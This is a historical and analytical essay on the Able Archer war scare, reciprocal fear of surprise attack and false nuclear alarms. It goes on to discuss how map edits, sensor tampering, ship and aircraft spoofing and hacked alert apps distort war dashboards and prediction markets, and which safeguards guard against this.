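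Miles replies that this story relies almost entirely on Western documents and on Gordievsky. Working from East German, Czechoslovak and other archives, he found officials who knew the exercise's script beforehand and reported on it calmly. The Stasi had a spy inside NATO headquarters who saw no sign of war preparations. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner incident, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. No one has found the cable that Gordievsky remembered. Several Soviet generals and diplomats later said that they had never feared an attack or had never heard of the exercise.

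Miles's best military argument is that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Commanders who suspected a trick would hardly have relaxed then. However, according to the Board, Soviet aircraft were grounded until the 10th, which would weaken the argument. Miles's witnesses also had reason to play down any fear, because admitting it would have been embarrassing, and the KGB's archive remains closed.

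Documents gathered by the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that campaigns for declassification, complicate his account. In February 1984 a Soviet General Staff journal complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparation for "large-scale aggression". Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe during the scare, wrote in 1989 that one Soviet air army's alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Two senior CIA officials called it "a worrisome episode". After a court allowed the CIA to withhold the original memo, the State Department deleted Perroots's memo and the CIA's reply from its official history.

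Most likely, some Soviet air commanders were seriously worried for about a week, but the political leaders were not. There is little evidence that the world was on the brink of nuclear war. RYAN probably played only a small part. The clearest examples of inflated reporting from London date from the following spring, and Schaefer and colleagues show that East Germany did not start systematic collection until 1985.

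### Fear of the other side's fear

Perroots was concerned about the danger of an American response. He had seen the Soviet alert and advised against raising his own side's readiness. In 1989 he asked what might have happened if American forces had also begun to prepare.

The economist Thomas Schelling had described this danger in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His example was a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

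Some invented numbers show how the fear compounds. Suppose a government values peace at 100, a war in which it strikes first at 80, and a war in which the enemy strikes first at 0. If p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − p), so striking is better when p is above 20%. The government sees a 15% chance that the enemy is bent on war, which isn't enough to justify an attack. But it also sees a 10% chance that a peaceful enemy would strike out of fear. The total risk is then 15% + (85% × 10%), or 23.5%, so the government attacks, even though the enemy probably wanted peace.

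Schelling recognised that two calm governments that know each other's preferences can avoid this trap, since each can safely wait if the other does. The danger comes from uncertainty and from warning systems that make mistakes, and it also depends on how much a first strike gains. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, striking first may be worth only 2, and the government should wait unless it is at least 98% sure of an attack. This is the argument for hiding missiles in submarines. In the early 1980s most Soviet submarines were in port and the bombers would have taken hours or days to prepare, so Soviet planners had some reason to think that waiting could cost them most of their forces.

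The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1976 how such fears build up over years. In his spiral model, a state arms to protect itself, and its neighbour sees the weapons as a threat and arms in turn. Neither realises how threatening it looks, so each concludes that the other must be aggressive. For example, the Board reported that President Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 also dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda.

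The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had earlier put arms races into equations, and a simplified version gives the gain of a spiral:

Gain over one round = a × b

Here a is how much the Soviet side raises its readiness for each step up by the American side, and b is how much the American side raises its readiness for each step up by the Soviet side. The gain is a times b. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, the gain is 0.45, and an initial step eventually grows by about 80%. The American forces did not respond to the Soviet alert, so b and the gain were both close to zero that week, however nervous the Soviet commanders were.

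Jervis thought the spiral model was right for some conflicts and wrong for others. If the adversary is planning an attack, as Germany was in the 1930s, reassurance invites it and firmness may prevent it. Officials have to choose before they know which kind of adversary they face. The Board suggested weighing the harm each mistake would do as well as its likelihood. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Soviet alarm is propaganda and a 20% chance that it is real. If treating real fear as a bluff does 100 units of harm and treating a bluff as real fear does 5, dismissing the alarm does 20 units of harm on average and taking it seriously does 4.

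Reagan came to take the Soviet fear seriously. A week after Able Archer he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government ought to reassure them. Here Soviet alarm led to a calming response, although the diary doesn't mention the exercise or RYAN.

### The test of 1914

The mobilisations of July 1914 are the standard example of both theories. Russia ordered its whole army to mobilise on 30 July, two days after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Germany's war plan assumed that it could defeat France before the slower Russian army was ready, so each day of Russian preparation left Germany less time to do so. Germany demanded on 31 July that Russia stop, then mobilised and declared war on 1 August. Three days later its troops entered Belgium on the way to France. Schelling argued that railway timetables and the advantage of speed had hurried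 governments into a war that might have been avoided with slower armies.

Many historians doubt that fear played so large a part in the outbreak of war in 1914. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted a war, or at least accepted a high risk of one, to win a dominant position in Europe. Marc Trachtenberg later showed that the ministers who ordered mobilisation generally understood that it meant war, so the timetables didn't trap them unawares. German generals feared that Russia would be too strong by about 1917, not that it would attack by surprise that summer.

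The 1914 crisis therefore supports a narrower claim than people usually use it to support. Mobilisation cut the time for diplomacy from weeks to hours, but leaders who badly wanted peace might still have used those hours, and several did not want it badly enough.

### Alarms that people stopped

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had only minutes to assess the warning. He judged that nobody would begin a nuclear war with so few missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing. He reported a false alarm. The satellite's sensors had probably picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

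Petrov, whom admirers often credit with saving the world, had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and they had their own radars to consult. Miles concludes that the General Staff was not expecting an attack, because it accepted Petrov's verdict at once.

A score such as RYAN's could have done real damage here, because an alarm is more convincing to someone who already expects war. Suppose the satellites give a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and never miss a real attack. If Petrov had put the chance of an attack that night at one in 100,000, the alarm should have raised it to only about 1%. If months of frightening reports had persuaded him that the chance was one in 100, the same alarm would have raised it to 91%.

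The United States had similar scares. On 9 November 1979, screens at the command that watches for attacks on North America showed a massive Soviet launch because test data had got into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. On 3 June 1980, displays at other command centres showed two missiles, then hundreds. A computer chip worth less than a dollar had failed and was inserting twos in place of zeros. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the warning sensors had detected no launch.

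The United States seeks confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile. If each gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000, independently of the other, both would do so on the same night about once in 2,700 years. The second sensor helps only because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. It wouldn't have helped much in January 1995, when Russian radars tracked a research rocket from Norway, because the rocket was real. Officers brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase before they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had sent a notice weeks earlier, but it never reached the radar crews.

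### Hotlines and advance notice

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode, so Moscow and Washington set up a direct line the next year. The line carried written text, which gave both sides time to translate and think. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when each wanted the other to understand what its ships were doing.

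Able Archer also pointed to a need for routine notices. By the spring of 1984, according to the National Security Archive, some American officials thought it wise to warn the Soviet Union before nuclear exercises. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, offices in each capital that exchange notices around the clock. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, and another in 1989 covered large bomber exercises. European states had agreed in 1986 to announce big troop exercises 42 days ahead, though Able Archer would have been exempt because it involved too few troops.

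A notice of a military exercise is easy to send, so a government planning an attack can send one too. In February 2022 Russian troops were in Belarus for an exercise that both countries had announced would end on 20 February. The troops stayed, and four days later many of them invaded Ukraine. Notices and hotlines work best against mistakes, such as those of 1979, 1980 and 1995. States need inspectors or satellites to detect deceit by checking whether the troops have gone home.

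### A secret score and a public one

RYAN and today's war dashboards share several weaknesses. Their makers choose the indicators and weights by judgment, with no record of past outcomes to test them against, and treat reports that trace back to one source as independent. Both also give a single number without showing the assumption that makes it a warning. The KGB's assumption was that a stronger America would attack, and StrikeRadar's is that several high signals together mean real danger.

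Secrecy made RYAN safer in one way, because its score could not start a bank run or a rush for petrol, or commit a leader in front of voters. It also hid the score from people who might have corrected it. Outsiders in Britain could not tell Moscow that its supposed evidence of war was an ordinary appeal for blood donors, and the Soviet officers who knew had little reason to say so.

The largest difference between RYAN and a public dashboard is the audience. RYAN's reports went to the few men who could order a launch, while a mistaken dashboard can reach millions of people who can't. A dashboard's score could still end up in intelligence reports, because officers with a quota to fill will copy whatever is publicly available. In 1984 an officer turned a BBC item into an urgent message to Moscow. An officer under the same orders today could send a screenshot of a war dashboard, and Moscow would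 not see that the score was partly computed from BBC headlines.

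## How bettors, officials and adversaries distort the data

The KGB officers who reported a blood drive as a possible sign of war were trying to satisfy their headquarters. Other people deliberately falsify evidence about a crisis. Bettors do it to win, governments to conceal what they are about to do, and adversaries to frighten a population.

Prediction markets have only recently made profit a common motive for distorting the data. Each contract names a map, report or sensor as its resolution source, which settles the bet, so a bettor who can change that source can win even with a wrong prediction about the war.

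People can distort the data by changing the event itself, feeding false signals to the sensor that measures it, altering the map or report that analysts publish, or taking over the channel that carries warnings to the public.

| Point of attack | Case | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| The event | American bombers fly west as a decoy, June 2025 | Concealment |
| The sensor | False tracks of warships, 2020–21 | Unknown, possibly intimidation |
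| The sensor | Sudden temperature jumps at a Paris airport, April 2026 | Probably profit |
| The published map | A false Russian advance in Myrnohrad, November 2025 | Probably profit |
| The published report | Threats against an Israeli journalist, March 2026 | Profit |
| The alert channel | Fake nuclear warnings in Ukraine and Russia, November 2026 | Probably intimidation |

An altered map misleads only the people who rely on it, and other maps will contradict it. But a false sensor reading spreads to every program that uses the sensor, and a false alert reaches the public before any analyst can check it.

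Changing the event itself would be the hardest distortion to detect, because every honest source would confirm the outcome. Nobody has documented a bettor who started or delayed an attack to win a contract. The closest case is an American soldier accused of using secret information to bet on the operation to seize Nicolás Maduro. The US Department of Justice says he placed about 13 bets, all on "yes", but does not accuse him of altering the operation.

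### The Myrnohrad map edit

On 15 November 2025, Russian troops were on the outskirts of Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, and Polymarket had a contract on whether they would capture it by the end of the day. According to the rules, which the trading tracker Struct reproduces, "Yes" would win if any part of the intersection of Vatutina and Puhachova streets was red on the Institute for the Study of War's map by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time. The institute is a Washington research group whose work journalists, officials and soldiers use. DeepState, a Ukrainian map, would count only if the institute's map was unavailable.

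Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* describes a bet on whether a Ukrainian town would fall to Russia by a given day. It reports possible profits of up to 33,000%, which implies that a "yes" share paying $1 sold for about 0.3 cents because hardly anybody expected the town to fall. Somebody at the think tank then coloured an intersection in the town red on its map, although there was no sign that Russian troops had reached it. Polymarket paid the people who had bet on "yes", and the think tank's map no longer showed the intersection in red the next morning.

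Accounts of the timing differ. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November. If so, the edit could have come before or after the contract's deadline.

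In its statement of 17 November, the institute called the edit unauthorised, apologised, and said that staff had removed it before the next day's work began. The statement did not mention betting. The day after the statement, the institute removed one of its mapping researchers from its list of the map's authors. Responsible Statecraft cites one unnamed source who indicated that he had been fired, which the institute did not confirm. Militarnyi's *In November, an ISW Analyst Manipulated the Situation in Myrnohrad* adds that nobody knows whether his actions were connected to the bets.

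The evidence for a profit motive is therefore circumstantial but fairly strong. An unauthorised edit covering the one crossroads named in a contract, around the time the contract expired, is unlikely to be a coincidence. The sums were modest. Responsible Statecraft puts the total amount bet on Myrnohrad, not the winnings, at $1.3 million. Struct lists $289,000 and 576 traders for the 15 November contract, so the larger figure probably covers several deadlines.

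The institute then began adding a note to the map while its staff are changing it, marking the map as unfinished. A second note replaces it when the day's changes are final. Nasha Niva's *Institute for the Study of War Employee Edited Combat Map* (2025) reports that Polymarket also changed its rules, so that the red must stay on the map through the next full daily update. This wording appears in a later contract on a village in north-eastern Ukraine, copied in Orrery's *Will Russia capture Myropillia by May 31?* (2026). If the institute skips a day, the red must stay until the next finished update.

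An overnight edit would no longer win such a bet, but an edit that colleagues missed for a day still could. The original contract already excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", but it paid out anyway because nobody applied the exclusion in time.

The institute told 404 Media that it strongly objects to betting on its maps and does not consent to it. DeepState has the same complaint. Ten days after the edit, Pentagon Pizza Watch added DeepState's live map to Polyglobe, its globe of Polymarket bets. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket*, DeepState said it had never given permission, and Pentagon Pizza Watch apologised and removed the map. Mapmakers can't easily stop strangers from betting on what they publish, and those bets give people a reason to bribe or threaten their staff.

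### False results from an honest source

A contract can also pay the wrong side even when its source is accurate. In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to an American minerals deal before April, with about $7 million in trading. No qualifying deal existed, but someone proposed "yes" as the result. Others challenged the proposal, but the vote that settles Polymarket's disputes upheld it. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue that public evidence can't ensure a correct payout if the people who apply it can profit from ignoring it.

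They propose that voters put up money that they lose if a second, more trusted reviewer finds that they backed a false result. Cheating doesn't pay if:

Money needed to control the vote ≥ what a cheat could win

If half of the money voters stake is enough to control the vote, and a false result would be worth $2 million, voters must together stake at least $4 million to keep manipulation from being profitable. They also need to be paid a fee for checking evidence. In a simulation that used past Polymarket data and the researchers' middle assumption about the cost of checking, this fee was at most about $120 for 99% of the contracts that the system accepted.

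This would probably have prevented the minerals payout, but not necessarily the one on Myrnohrad. Even a careful reviewer would have seen a red intersection on the institute's map. To stop the payout, the reviewer would have had to compare that map with others or decide that the edit was an "error" under the rules.

### Pressure on a journalist and a thermometer

On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported the impact in a short post. Bettors staked more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. Fabian's report of an impact therefore threatened the winnings of people who had bet "no".

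In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026), Fabian describes how strangers emailed him to ask for a correction, claiming that only fragments of an interceptor had fallen. Somebody circulated a forged screenshot that appeared to show him agreeing. A colleague at another news outlet passed on a request to change the story, then learned that the acquaintance who had made it had placed bets. The acquaintance offered him a share of the winnings. A man calling himself Haim wrote that Fabian was about to cost his group $900,000, threatened his life, and gave details about his family.

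Fabian went to the police. He told the Washington Post that he had at least considered revising the report, but he stood by it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

If he had given in, the error would have spread beyond the bet, because dashboards that count missile impacts and programs that read headlines depend on reports like his. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) relates the case to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in its value. The article argues that markets were supposed to reward people for finding the truth, but a large bet on a short report also rewards them for changing the report.

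A month later, suspect readings came from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, which Polymarket used to settle bets on the city's daily high temperature. The readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. The second jump, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C, took 12 minutes and came after the day had begun to cool, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Bettors staked about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, more than twice the usual amount for each.

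One Polymarket trader bet $119 and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The stake was 20 times the trader's usual bet, and one weather station had recorded a jump that no other station in the area did. France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police, citing "physical findings" on one of its instruments, according to DL News. Police were still investigating in late April, and neither the tampering nor the trader's involvement had been proven.

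Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly at a Paris airport weather station, told Insurance Journal that pilots and controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings. On 19 April Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, but bettors still had an incentive to tamper with the readings. Some bettors can also move the financial price that settles a contract, a risk that *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines for Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts.

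### The Pentagon pizza indicator

The theory that pizza orders give away military operations dates back to at least January 1991. Frank Meeks, who owned 43 Domino's outlets around Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that month that his drivers were awake when journalists were asleep. He said the CIA had ordered 21 pizzas, a record for one night, on 1 August 1990, hours before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

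An account on X called the Pentagon Pizza Report uses Google Maps to track how busy pizzerias near the Pentagon are. At 6:59 p.m. on 12 June 2025, it reported a huge surge, shortly before Israel attacked Iran. That is the best-known success among the account's hundreds of posts.

In 2026 a blogger collected 648 of the account's posts to test its record, and chose three operations before looking at the data. These were the campaign against Yemen's Houthis in the spring of 2025, the bombing of Fordow that June, and the capture of Maduro in January 2026. The blogger used a bar near the Pentagon, which the account also reports on, as a control. A busy Friday would fill both the bar and the pizzerias, so only a difference between them should suggest that staff were working late.

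The blogger found no unusual gap before the raid on Fordow or the capture of Maduro. Some readers objected that the bar was a poor control because it might empty when Pentagon staff work late, but that would have widened the gap before a raid and made the signal easier to find.

The null result is still weak evidence. A long break in the account's posts meant the Houthi campaign had to be excluded, which left two events. The account probably posts more when pizzerias are unusually busy, so its posts aren't a regular record of activity. Collecting Google Maps data every few hours would allow a much better test. For now there is no good reason to think the indicator works, and StrikeRadar has already dropped it.

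Officials know that people track pizza orders near the Pentagon for signs of military action. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said on Fox News that he had thought of ordering "lots of pizza on random nights" to confuse the watchers, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Unveils Plan To Order 'Decoy Pizzas' To Foil Pentagon Trackers*. He was joking, but the tactic could work. If pizzerias were busy on 60% of nights before an operation and 10% of other nights, a busy night would be six times as likely before an operation. Decoy orders that made them busy on a random 30% of nights would raise those figures to 72% and 37%, so a busy night would be only about twice as likely before an operation.

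US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the bombing of Fordow worked partly because planners took into account that people watch public data. On 21 June 2025 a group of B-2 bombers flew west from Missouri over the Pacific, and flight trackers and reporters followed it. Seven others flew east to Iran almost unnoticed. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later described the westbound group as a decoy. The trackers' data was accurate, so checking it would not have exposed the deception.

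### Ships and aircraft in the wrong place

Large merchant ships and airliners broadcast their identity and position by radio, and volunteers and companies collect the signals into public maps. Most positions come from satellite navigation, so the maps can be wrong because someone sent a false broadcast or because interference misled the ship's or aircraft's receiver. Sending false data like this is called spoofing, the same word regulators use for the fake orders Navinder Singh Sarao placed in the futures market.

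In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, documented nearly 100 false ship tracks dating back to 2020. Almost all were for warships, mostly from NATO and other European countries. Bergman compared some of the tracks with satellite images and found empty water where the tracks placed the ships.

In June 2021, public ship-tracking maps showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa on the night of the 18th and approaching Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. Five days later, Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. A monitor that counted warships near Crimea would have raised a false alarm on the 18th and a true one on the 23rd, from signals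 that looked alike. Nobody has established who sent the false tracks. They made NATO look aggressive, which points towards Russia but doesn't prove it was responsible.

Interference with navigation affects many more ships. During Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 affected ships a day in and around the Gulf. On 17 June two tankers, Front Eagle and Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days earlier, Front Eagle's signal had shown it on land in Iran. The United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement, so interference may not have contributed.

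Finland's coastguard said in 2024 that some tankers in the Baltic falsified their positions to hide visits to Russian ports. Aircraft positions can also be badly wrong. Some airliners over the eastern Mediterranean appeared on maps at Beirut airport. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 by August. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, in Estonia, for a month in spring 2024 after GPS interference made two of its aircraft turn back.

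Such errors could raise StrikeRadar's risk estimate, because it counts a fall in the number of airliners over Iran as a warning. If interference moved 30 of 100 airliners to false positions outside the country, the count would drop to 70 even though none had changed course. The lower count would still be some evidence of danger, since armies often jam navigation when they expect an attack, but they also jam it for months at a time to protect themselves from drones.

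### The fake nuclear alerts of November 2026

At about 10:48 p.m. on Sunday 1 November 2026, Air Alert, Ukraine's main air-raid app, began sending people in Kyiv and other areas false warnings of radiation, a chemical attack and street fighting. One message announced the launch of an Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The app had 6.6 million active users in January, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*. Antoniuk received several of the alerts and found that they looked genuine and used the app's familiar voice.

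Ukraine's air force denied the radiation threat on Telegram soon after the fake alerts, and an all-clear followed each one, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried as *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026). The developers switched off notifications. By early Monday notifications were working again, but the app's map of incoming threats was not.

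About three hours after the first Ukrainian alert, at around 2:45 a.m. Moscow time, users of the Russian emergency ministry's app received a warning that nuclear warheads were on their way. It told them to stock up on three weeks' food and shelter in basements. The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026) lists at least ten regions where the warning appeared, including St Petersburg and the Moscow region. The message was full of profanity and named the P1-SUN, a Ukrainian drone for shooting down other drones, as the delivery system.

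A previously unknown group called Hitcore Corp claimed the attack on the Ukrainian app, and Ukraine's air force blamed Russia. DC8044, which describes itself as an independent hacking community in Kyiv, claimed the attack on the Russian one and published technical details. Antoniuk presents the second attack as retaliation for the first, but The Insider found no confirmation that the two were connected, and Reuters could not verify who was responsible for either.

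Residents of Kyiv who spoke to Reuters were calm. A businessman said he was briefly surprised before he realised what had happened, and that his family and friends hadn't panicked either. These are only a few interviews, but they fit the research on public behaviour in disasters. Ukrainians also had several ways to check whether the alerts were real. The alerts were in Russian, although official messages must be in Ukrainian, and the sirens and Kyiv's own city app worked separately. When Hawaii's emergency agency sent its false alert in 2018, phones received no correction for 38 minutes.

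The Russian ministry did not disclose how many people received the warning. It stressed that its sirens, text messages and broadcasts were unaffected and that the app was only a supplementary channel.

The hack could do more harm later than it did that night. Ukrainian authorities were warning of another large Russian strike within days, and people who had just received a fake alert might hesitate to believe a real one. Hackers had already used this tactic in 2023, when some put false air-raid warnings on Russian radio stations and others sent some users of an Israeli rocket-warning app a notice about a nuclear bomb.

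A false alert can also mislead a foreign government. The KGB's RYAN list of warning signs included civil defence measures, because a state about to launch a first strike would want its people in shelters before the other side retaliated. An order for Russians to go to their basements would match that sign. Nothing in the reports suggests that either army believed the other side's alert, but a better-written message at a tenser moment would be more dangerous.

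### Why inputs must be independent

Many monitors combine several inputs, partly so that one false input can't determine the score. The protection depends on how many separate sources an adversary would have to corrupt. Suppose a monitor sounds an alarm when at least three of its five inputs are high, and an adversary has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each source. If each input has its own source, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.9%. If three of the inputs share a source, corrupting that source is enough to set off the alarm, and the other two inputs can't set it off by themselves. The chance of a false alarm is then 10%, the same as for a monitor with a single input.

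The way a monitor combines its inputs also affects how much one bad sensor can distort the result. Suppose four weather stations around Paris had recorded 16.9°C, 17.0°C, 17.1°C and 17.2°C while the one at Charles de Gaulle recorded 21.9°C. The average would have been 18.0°C, about a degree higher than without the bad sensor. The median, or middle value, would have been 17.1°C, almost unchanged. But if three of the five feeds had carried the Charles de Gaulle reading, the median would have been 21.9°C.

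StrikeRadar is exposed to both problems because it adds up its inputs instead of taking their median, and three of its six signals use the same two news feeds.

Dependence between inputs can be harder to see when they look different. A single source of interference can shift the reported positions of both ships and aircraft, which seem like separate evidence in World Monitor's security score, and the score also counts the jamming itself. Two war maps may also rely on the same video from the front. The Institute for the Study of War found AI-altered footage featuring at least ten Russian regiments and brigades, and a Russian blogger who posted such footage credited one brigade with seizing seven settlements more than ten kilometres beyond the real front line. Two mapmakers who believed him would have made the same mistake.

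The best checks collect data in a physically different way from the source they are checking. Webcams exposed the false track of HMS Defender because they do not use ship broadcasts. Readings from neighbouring stations made the Paris temperatures look suspicious. But an adversary who can corrupt one source may well be able to corrupt another, so the true chance of a false alarm is higher than a calculation that treats the attacks as independent would give.

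### Safeguards for data sources

Organisations that publish maps or alerts can require a second person to approve each change, a rule Hawaii's agency lacked in 2018. They can also keep a public log of changes, which would have shown when the Myrnohrad intersection turned red. If they mark unfinished work, as the Institute for the Study of War now does, both readers and programs can wait for the finished version.

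A monitor's maker can limit how much any source counts, compare each source with others, and show which ones caused a jump. Smoothing helps against short deceptions. If a false input pushed StrikeRadar's reading from 40 to 100 for one half-hour update, and the site smoothed it only once, the display would rise to about 47. If the deception lasted six hours, the display would close half the remaining gap every three hours and reach 85. Because the display falls slowly, it would still be in the low 60s twelve hours after the input was corrected.

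Betting exchanges can choose sources that are harder to tamper with, but doing so can create conflicts of interest. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi will settle some weather contracts on The Weather Company's data, and that the company will show Kalshi's odds in its Weather Channel app. A company with many stations is better placed than a bettor to spot one bad reading, but this one will also be a business partner of the exchange whose bets it settles. Exchanges could also limit the size of war contracts that depend on one map or one reporter, since smaller winnings attract fewer cheats.

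Most of these measures take time, and the acceptable delay depends on the use. Settling a bet on a village can wait a day for the next map. An oil trader might wait an hour. A ballistic missile can reach Kyiv within minutes, so an air-raid app has to send its alert at once, without waiting for confirmation. People then need a second, separately run channel where they can check the alert on their way to the shelter.
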